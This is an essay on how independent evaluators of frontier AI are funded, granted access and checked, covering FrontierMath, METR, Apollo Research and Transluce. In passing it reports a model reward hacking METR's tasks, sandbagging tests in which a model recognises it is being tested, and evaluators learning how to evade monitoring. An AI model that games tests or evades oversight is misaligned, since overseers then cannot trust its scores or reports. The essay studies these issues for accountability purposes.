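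So nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the 25 per cent score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but wrote that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete", as quoted in the economist Paul Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. An OpenAI researcher also said that the company had not used them to guide o3's development. Outsiders could not check either statement. The second matters more, because a company can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying several experimental versions of a model on the problems and continuing with whichever does best.

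When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10 per cent on Epoch AI's own test, as Gülen reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025). The two tests differed too much to show whether OpenAI's December score was inflated. OpenAI said that it had tuned the released model for speed. Epoch AI added that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or more computing power, and that OpenAI's score might cover a different set of problems, 180 from an earlier version instead of the 290 in Epoch AI's test. Only OpenAI could have arranged a proper repeat, with the December model, the same problems and the same settings.

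### What Epoch AI has changed since

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such agreements itself. Its later disclosures are much more specific. FrontierMath now has an ordinary part, Tiers 1 to 3, and a harder Tier 4. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI also disclosed that xAI paid for the Grok 4 evaluation and provided computing credits. It mentions, too, that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which could be a conflict of interest when it tests a model from a company it has invested in.

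The exact split lets readers look for signs that OpenAI's access helped its models. In the ordinary part, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what a leak would produce.

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring about the ordinary part, because Epoch AI holds back just 53 solutions there, and a gap would have to reach about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. A leak that added 5 points to OpenAI's score would almost certainly go unnoticed.

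Epoch AI also began to publish a dated list of changes to the benchmark. In January 2026 it corrected two Tier 4 problems. One had been graded incorrectly, and only OpenAI models gained a point from the correction. The other had an error in the question, and when Epoch AI reran the stronger models on the corrected problem, only two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved it. Somebody who distrusts Epoch AI will notice that both corrections helped OpenAI, which funded the benchmark. The corrections may well have been right, since OpenAI's models were strong at mathematics, but an outsider would have to see the two problems to be sure.

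A much larger correction followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the new version, released that June, addressed errors in 42 per cent of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar.

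Rerunning the test with the old answer key would not have revealed these errors, because the scores would have been nearly the same. To find them, people had to work through the problems again with help from AI. Epoch AI lists this audit among its engagements with OpenAI, so the company with the closest tie to the benchmark was also involved in correcting it.

Outsiders can now check most of Epoch AI's procedure by reading the prompt and the code and trying 12 public problems, but they cannot check the score on the private problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark that avoids part of this difficulty. It consists of problems that mathematicians have not solved, and a computer can check any proposed solution. Because nobody knows the answers, OpenAI cannot have them in advance. But the test is useful only for very strong models, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the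 problems.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measurement, the "time horizon", shows what outsiders can do with published methods. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI agent would succeed half the time. METR estimates it by giving an agent tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. The result depends on the choice of tasks, the scoring and the shape of the curve, and a sceptic could question any of them.

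METR has released its analysis code and the results of individual runs, though it keeps many of the tasks private. Other researchers can therefore fit a different curve to the same results. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord found in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a simpler model fitted METR's results well. In that model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person.

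In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set and moved to different testing software. It announced the change, called the new version Time Horizon 1.1 and retested models under the new conditions. OpenAI praises this in its playbook because readers could otherwise have mistaken a change in the test for an improvement in the models.

In March METR corrected its modelling, which cut the reported horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, so a horizon of five hours might drop to four. The correction made AI look less capable, which would not have helped a company that wanted to impress investors or an evaluator that wanted to alarm the public.

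The scoring can matter even more than the curve. GPT-5.4 at first seemed to have a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, where the model exploited a shortcut in the test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An outsider with METR's code and a table of passes and failures could calculate either figure, but would need to read the logs to tell whether the reviewers were right to disqualify those runs.

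### How many tasks a comparison needs

Even a perfectly fair repeat will rarely give exactly the same score. Suppose Farah and her rival each test a model on 100 tasks that they draw separately from the same large collection, and the model really succeeds on about 40 per cent of such tasks. One of them may happen to draw harder tasks than the other. The standard error, the usual measure of how much the gap between their scores varies by chance, is

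√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 percentage points.

By the usual 95 per cent standard, a gap between two scores must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points here, to stand out from chance. If Farah reports 40 per cent and her rival reports 50, nobody can conclude from the scores that either was biased.

Bias in a professional evaluator would probably be smaller than that. Suppose Farah's tie leads her to report 40 per cent where a neutral evaluator would report 45. With 100 tasks each, the comparison would detect this 5-point lean only about one time in nine. Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, known as 80 per cent power. The number of tasks each evaluator would need is

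(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530.

Few evaluations are that large, especially if each task takes an agent several hours. The recommended split makes the problem worse, because an evaluator with 100 tasks who keeps 25 for the final score can only detect a gap of about 27 points or more. But a regulator could reach 1,530 tasks by combining comparisons of the same two evaluators over several years, and see whether one was consistently more lenient.

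Using the same tasks helps a great deal, because neither evaluator can get a higher score by drawing an easier set. Only the tasks on which they disagree affect the gap between their scores. If they disagree on 15 of 100 tasks, a gap of about 8 points is unlikely to be due to chance. At that rate of disagreement, detecting a 5-point lean takes about 470 shared tasks, less than a third of the earlier number. Sharing tasks helps less if the model often succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next, although running each task several times reduces that variation. Shared tasks can't reveal whether Farah chose a slanted set, so a thorough check would include some new ones.

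Publishing a score's uncertainty at least stops readers from overinterpreting small differences. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent, roughly the range that is compatible with the result. Another model that answers 87 correctly may therefore be no better. The same caution applies when a company calls a model safer because its score has moved by 3 points.

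### Leaked, hazardous and missing tests

Publishing a test makes it easier to repeat but can also ruin it. AI companies train their models on large amounts of internet text, so public questions and answers may end up in the training data. Some test authors include a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that makes copies easier to find. ISED still considers it hard to keep public material out of training, and warns that companies can also generate new practice questions from the published ones. It thinks evaluators can substantially reduce the risk only by withholding a large proportion of their tests.

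A held-out set of questions makes the score more trustworthy but the evaluator harder to check. If only Farah has the questions, readers have to trust that she marked the answers fairly and did not pass the questions to a friend at the company. She could keep the questions unpublished and still let a second evaluator with different funders repeat the test.

Testing a model can also expose the test questions, because the evaluator has to send them to whoever hosts the model. Epoch AI ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through a different provider, Fireworks, to protect its problems. Evaluators can do this only if the developer lets others host the model.

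Some test materials are too dangerous to publish, such as questions and answers about making a biological weapon or a full account of a successful jailbreak. ISED recommends that evaluators describe how they created and checked the test, give harmless examples if possible, and share the details only with vetted people who need them. The public then has to rely on those people, much as it does with a redacted report.

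A test may also give the same misleading result every time. Apollo Research examined whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of these runs, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, according to OpenAI's playbook. A second evaluator who repeated the test exactly would probably see the same good behaviour but learn no more about what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test.

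Replication also cannot reveal risks that no one examined. If an AI company steers every evaluator towards hacking and biology, they may all agree while a danger in how the company uses its own agents goes unnoticed. Evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing which risks they considered and why they left some out. People with different convictions could then object before testing starts.

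Replicable methods are most useful for automated tests with clear scores, and less useful for an embedded evaluator who looks for weaknesses in a monitoring system. A second expert could confirm that each reported weakness was real, but could not confirm whether the first evaluator had left one out.

Someone also has to repeat the tests. Pollution auditors in Gujarat knew that engineers would recheck some factories, whereas an AI evaluator may reasonably expect that no one will rerun its tests. A rival can rerun them fairly cheaply if the model is on sale to the public. But METR tested AI companies' internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, and nobody can repeat that work unless the companies provide the same models again.

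## Whether dependence on model access and compute works like payment

METR takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it cannot test an unreleased model unless the company that built it agrees. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given METR "access and tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Some critics think this help compromises METR much as a fee would. Others reply that nobody can examine a model without using it.

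### What evaluators receive besides money

Free use of a model is the easiest kind of help to value, because companies sell the same thing to customers by the token. Other kinds have no market price:

- Unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies supplied their internal models along with the raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers.
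- Internal information. The same companies told METR how they monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving.
- Staff time. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company answered its questions in writing and key employees gave interviews.
- Equipment and space. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce accepts no payment for its work there, but that OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace.

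Whether free model use works like payment depends on what the evaluator does with it. Suppose Gita runs a small evaluator on $3 million a year, and an AI company gives her free model use that would otherwise cost $600,000. She uses $200,000 worth to test the company's models and $400,000 worth to write her own software. If the company cuts her off, the tests end and she no longer needs the $200,000 worth of model use for them. But she still has to write the software, so she has to find $400,000, about 13 per cent of her budget.

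The $400,000 is payment in kind because it covers an ordinary business expense. The $200,000 is closer to the access an inspector needs to do an inspection. METR uses its tokens for both purposes, so at least some of them are a financial benefit. An evaluator could show how large the benefit is by publishing how it used the tokens and what a customer would have paid for them.

### What each level of access allows an evaluator to find

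*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels, AL1 to AL3. In the table, these levels come between using the public product and working inside the company.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The released model, with its safeguards and usage limits | Faults that a customer could also find, but only after release |
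| AL1 | Questions and answers before release, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and minimal background information | Dangerous abilities that show in the answers, and ways past the safeguards |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gave each possible next word, and substantial information about it | More precise measurements, and weaknesses that the company's own tests suggest |
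| AL3 | Full internal workings, permission to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive information | Abilities that the model has but does not show when asked |
| Embedded | Live systems, documents and staff | Whether the company notices when its own agents misbehave, and what it does next |

An evaluator with access only to the public product may measure the company's filters. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer. Testing a version without safeguards would show which.

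The length of access also matters. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The longest assessments in the paper's classification last more than 20 working days, which leaves time to design new tests and rerun those that gave strange results.

A company can therefore influence a finding without pressuring the evaluator. An honest evaluator with AL1 access might report no sign of a dangerous ability that it would have found with AL3. Restricting access doesn't always help the company, though, because an evaluator that can't investigate a strange result may overestimate the danger.

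More access can also make an evaluator's reassurance more convincing. In its June 2026 progress report, METR wrote that the depth of access for its Frontier Risk Report had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. A company with good safeguards therefore has its own reason to let evaluators examine them.

### How access compares with a fee

| | Fee | Unreleased models and internal information | Free computing |
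|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company withdraw it? | Yes, when the contract ends | Yes, unless a contract or law guarantees it | Yes, unless a contract guarantees it |
| Can it depend on the findings? | A contract can forbid a bonus for good results, but the company may not rehire a harsh evaluator | The company may not invite a harsh evaluator again | The company may reduce the allowance |
| Can outsiders see it? | Yes, if the evaluator publishes the amount | They usually learn what the company provided, but seldom what it refused | Yes, if the evaluator publishes the value |
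| Is there another supplier? | Other clients, donors and governments | No | Donors could pay for it instead |

Access gives a company more power than a fee does, because an evaluator that loses a client can look for another, while only Anthropic can provide access to an unreleased Claude model. For example, the list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has 15 entries, from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and METR marks 12 of them "Partnership". The three marked "No company involvement" all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download and run.

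METR needs nobody's permission to test these downloadable models, so comparing its evaluations of them with its evaluations of Claude and GPT could in principle show whether dependence makes it more lenient. But three evaluations are too few, and the models differ from Claude and GPT in too many other ways.

The argument that access is not payment is that a METR researcher earns the same salary whether Anthropic opens one system or ten, and each additional system is another place to find something embarrassing. People don't think a bank is paying its examiner when it gives her a desk and shows her its loans. If access counted as payment, every thorough evaluation would be a paid one, and METR would look no different from Accenture, which takes a fee and also sells Anthropic's products.

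An AI company can send its evaluator away, unlike a bank, which can't refuse its examiner. METR's reputation, and probably some of its donations, depend on access to models that very few others outside the companies can test. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

The best evidence for her view comes from evaluators. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face incident. They stood by their findings, and their concern was partly for the public, because companies that regretted this investigation might not allow future ones. A ban on fees would not reduce this kind of pressure.

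*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a charity's grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a provider's free computing credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. Across 12 African evaluation projects, the study rated evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and models as partly independent at most. This result is partly due to the scoring, which considered whether evaluators could run hostile tests without risking their access. It does not show that any of these evaluators softened a finding.

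Model access isn't quite payment, but it gives the evaluator a conflict of interest at least as strong as a fee would. Dependence on free compute is easier to address because METR, with its recent funding, could probably afford to buy the tokens it uses for its own engineering.

### The October 2026 talks about publication

In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. A month earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

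The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. According to one of the sources, they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A worried engineer will say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. An evaluator limited to one company at a time becomes more dependent on that company and cannot compare its safeguards with a rival's.

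Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common when technology companies hire outside firms, and they do not necessarily stop an evaluator from publishing its conclusions. But how much it can publish depends on what counts as confidential. A person familiar with past dealings between companies and evaluators told Reuters that information a company considers intellectual property can also be important for judging a model's risk.

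Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

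Both replies are more consistent with the report than they may seem. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a company that can redact anything it considers confidential does not need to approve the full text. According to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced the terms for six METR employees. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

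The six have internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture are off limits.

The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third could matter more. For example, a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Monitoring that relies on reading a model's reasoning would then be less useful, and METR would want to know why.

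Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons Anthropic gave for them. The October terms extend this practice to METR's own reports about Anthropic.

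These are good terms for an evaluator that wants to publish bad news. They also give METR more to lose, because no law obliges Anthropic to keep the six in its offices. Anthropic says that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate. METR is fairly independent financially, but its operational independence is less clear, since the six need Anthropic's computers, tools and offices to do their work.

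### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed

OpenAI published its own principles in September. As Reuters summarised them, the company and the evaluator should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. Evaluators should control their findings, while companies may protect sensitive information. These principles allow almost any amount of access, as long as both sides agree to it first.

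The agreements of November 2026 are more specific. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the internal resources that OpenAI will share include source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research and Transluce are nevertheless narrower than Anthropic's with METR:

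| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Requests for more access | METR starts with access like that of the risk teams | OpenAI can refuse for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
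| Redactions | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Transluce's redaction clause is the broadest of these, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce can tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It is not allowed to publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings. Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee. It tells readers that its access is not "employee-like".

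OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce staff who will work there, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This could catch a tester who owns shares in a rival, but it could also keep out someone with a reputation for being difficult.

The agreement with METR covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. thezvi quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in October METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones is a harsh critic of the programme and disclosed a conflict of interest, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

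Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access covered the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

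Plans for further assessments also give evaluators an incentive to soften their tone, even if OpenAI makes no threats. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a larger assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. A second METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring also awaits agreement on its scope. Both evaluators may therefore be writing their first reports while negotiating for better access.

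### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

An evaluator learns a lot from a developer's staff who tell it where to look, so it matters whether those staff feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. A spokesperson told CNBC the reason was "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident.

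Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed the two men's account of the dismissals. It said that it was finalising contracts with outside evaluators and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

Both accounts could be true, because the researchers may have broken a company policy by telling evaluators something they thought the evaluators needed to know. Without knowing what the researchers shared, an outsider cannot judge whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished them for being candid. Balesni's description of his colleagues' fears is also second-hand, and he has an obvious grievance.

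Still, employees who heard about the dismissals have reason to be careful, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Three people who worked with evaluators lost their jobs over how they handled information, and most employees probably can't tell exactly which conversations are forbidden. A written rule would help. Anthropic's staff can point to the company's statement that they may talk to METR as they would to a colleague. OpenAI's list of approved staff gives the people on it similar protection. But if an employee who isn't on the list contacts Apollo about a problem, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss it in any depth, which could discourage employees who are already nervous.

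The three researchers saw the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access, and argued that the terms made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalled that during his last week he watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

### Critical findings and the ones nobody sees

METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 is the best evidence that an evaluator that depends on a developer can still report unfavorable findings. METR needed Anthropic's permission, systems and staff, but it told both the company and the public that it had found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic patched some of them and, seven months later, gave METR far more access.

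However, METR said that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Companies invite this kind of testing because they want to find and fix weaknesses. The pilot does not show how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that concluded the company's safety case was wrong, or whether METR would hesitate before publishing that conclusion.

METR described the vulnerabilities publicly only in general terms. Its 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some METR staff received a redacted version. This was reasonable, since a detailed account might teach an AI agent or a hacker how to evade the monitoring. But readers of the public description cannot tell how serious the problems appear in the full report.

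Softened findings are much harder to observe than critical ones. An evaluator can drop a line of enquiry after a discouraging meeting, or change "inadequate" to "could be improved" after the company comments on a draft. It can also decide not to ask for records it expects the company to withhold. Even the people who make these choices may attribute them to good manners or lack of time. Even a long list of critical reports by METR would not show how often this happens.

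For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. METR's judgement may have been entirely its own, but readers of the public version can't see what it left out.

Transluce has promised to publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which would reveal some of this. It would be more useful if evaluators also recorded the requests they considered but chose not to make, though few would want to.

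### Ways to reduce the dependence

The easiest remedy is to agree on access before the work starts. Early in METR's history, AI companies gave it non-public access and computing credits without formally committing to continue providing them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's view that evaluators needed such commitments. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that a company grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it tell the evaluator the reason.

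A contract of this kind stops a company from cutting off access to a system as soon as the evaluator finds a problem. It does not help near the end of the contract, when the evaluator hopes for another. The company could address this by committing to the evaluator's next assessment before reading the current report. It might then have to keep working with an evaluator it has come to dislike, but an outside evaluation is hardly independent if the company can drop evaluators it dislikes.

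Like the AI Evaluator Forum, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who assess similar risks. This gives evaluators and companies a standard to use when they disagree about access. If Anthropic's risk team can read the monitoring logs and METR can't, METR can point to the difference without proving that the logs contain anything important. The standard is weaker at a company that tells its own risk team very little, and it doesn't stop a company from ending the arrangement.

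Companies can fairly object that deep access creates a security risk. An evaluator with such access learns how the safeguards work and how to get past them, and a thief could steal that knowledge from the evaluator. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Working on company computers in the company's offices reduces this risk but makes evaluators more dependent on the company for equipment.

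Legal protection helps researchers who test public products without an invitation. Shayne Longpre and colleagues explained in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written to accompany an open letter in 2024, that the terms of service of popular models often forbid the kind of testing that reveals harmful behaviour. A company can close the account of anyone who does such testing, so a researcher who needs the same account for other work may decide not to take the risk.

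Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments, known as safe harbours. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it promises not to close their accounts for this work. The second commitment is harder to keep, because a researcher trying to extract weapon instructions looks much like a criminal doing the same. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could help by doing a review before testing, or at least after an unfair suspension.

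Safe harbours would make evaluation less dependent on the few organisations that companies invite, and an outsider with no special access to lose can say things that METR might hesitate to say. But safe harbours do not give anyone access to unreleased models or to a company's monitoring. An embedded evaluator would mainly benefit from the protection against lawsuits.

Only a law can take away the company's power to refuse access to all evaluators. Charnock and colleagues cite American rules on onsite inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat production. These inspectors usually work for the government, so a similar law for AI would most easily give access to a public institute such as CAISI. It could also let a regulator decide which private evaluators are entitled to access, as long as the regulator vets their security.

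The law would have to specify how much access it guarantees. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, which a company and an evaluator can interpret very differently. In a January paper, Charnock and colleagues try to make this word more precise with three levels of access. They suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL3 would suit a model with a very large jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation.

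A legal right of access would still leave some dependence. A company can obey the law while its engineers answer questions slowly or send an evaluator more documents than it can review. The Illinois law also lets a company hire a different evaluator the next year, so the current one would still have a reason to please it. A right of access would protect an evaluator much better if the company needed a regulator's consent to replace the evaluator.

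## How others can check findings that rest on confidential evidence

Deeper access lets an evaluator find more, but readers can usually check less of the result. When METR tests a Chinese model that anyone can download, a sceptic can run the same tasks. But METR can publish very little of what it reads in Anthropic's training records, so readers have to trust its account of what the records contain and what they mean. A legal right of access would not solve this, because evaluators would still have to keep companies' trade secrets.

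The clearest case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR called its access to Anthropic's data unprecedented but could not show readers most of the evidence that had persuaded it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow it down. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on these questions from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.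 The project began before Amodei's September pledge and is separate from the work of METR's six embedded employees.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on how efficiently it trained its models, figures on computing and headcount, and surveys of how much AI helped its staff. METR also read internal documents about research that AI had done by itself and interviewed about 15 key employees. In a summary that thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reports that the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic refused to provide data in a few cases. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

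METR therefore depended heavily on data that Anthropic's staff collected for it. Two Anthropic researchers met with the team often, gathered data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring this kind of acceleration, so it would have been foolish not to work with them. But a mistake in their data, or an assumption they no longer noticed, could easily have affected METR's results.

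The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

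The figure of 1.9 depends a good deal on the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR said it may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

An outsider checking the estimate with public data would also lack data on some of the most important models. According to thezvi, an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7, and adding the recent unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

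The interviews and surveys agreed with the benchmarks on the direction of the effect, but they are weak evidence of its size. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Progress had only doubled, but both figures could be right, because faster programming doesn't help much while a team waits for an experiment to finish. However, METR's 2025 trial with programmers had already shown that people can badly misjudge their own speed, and METR warned that the new self-reports were hard to interpret.

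*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the central estimate was the judgement of most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project. Readers would learn more if METR published each team member's estimate, with or without names, because estimates of 1.9 and 2.1 would show much closer agreement than estimates of 1.2 and 3. Before seeing the evidence, METR had thought that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. This reasoning is included in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. METR's earlier expectation counts somewhat against the suspicion that its staff found what they had been looking for.

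### What Anthropic withheld from readers

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could share its main conclusions freely. However, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the kinds of evidence that METR saw but could not describe, and they can be set beside what METR did publish:

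| Subject | What METR told readers | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | The AECI estimate, its uncertainty and METR's overall judgement | Key intermediate measures |
| Training methods | Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how much more the company gets from the same computing |
| Bottlenecks | METR saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months | Details of the bottlenecks it considered |
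| Future models | There is a significant risk of still faster progress | Forecasts |

The redactions about bottlenecks probably hinder readers the most. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view. Another expert with the same details might have disagreed, but readers can't see what changed METR's mind or judge whether it should have changed again.

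METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have no good reason to assume that this evidence would strengthen the published argument. That casts doubt on a popular reading of the report, expressed by thezvi, that METR was implying it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish.

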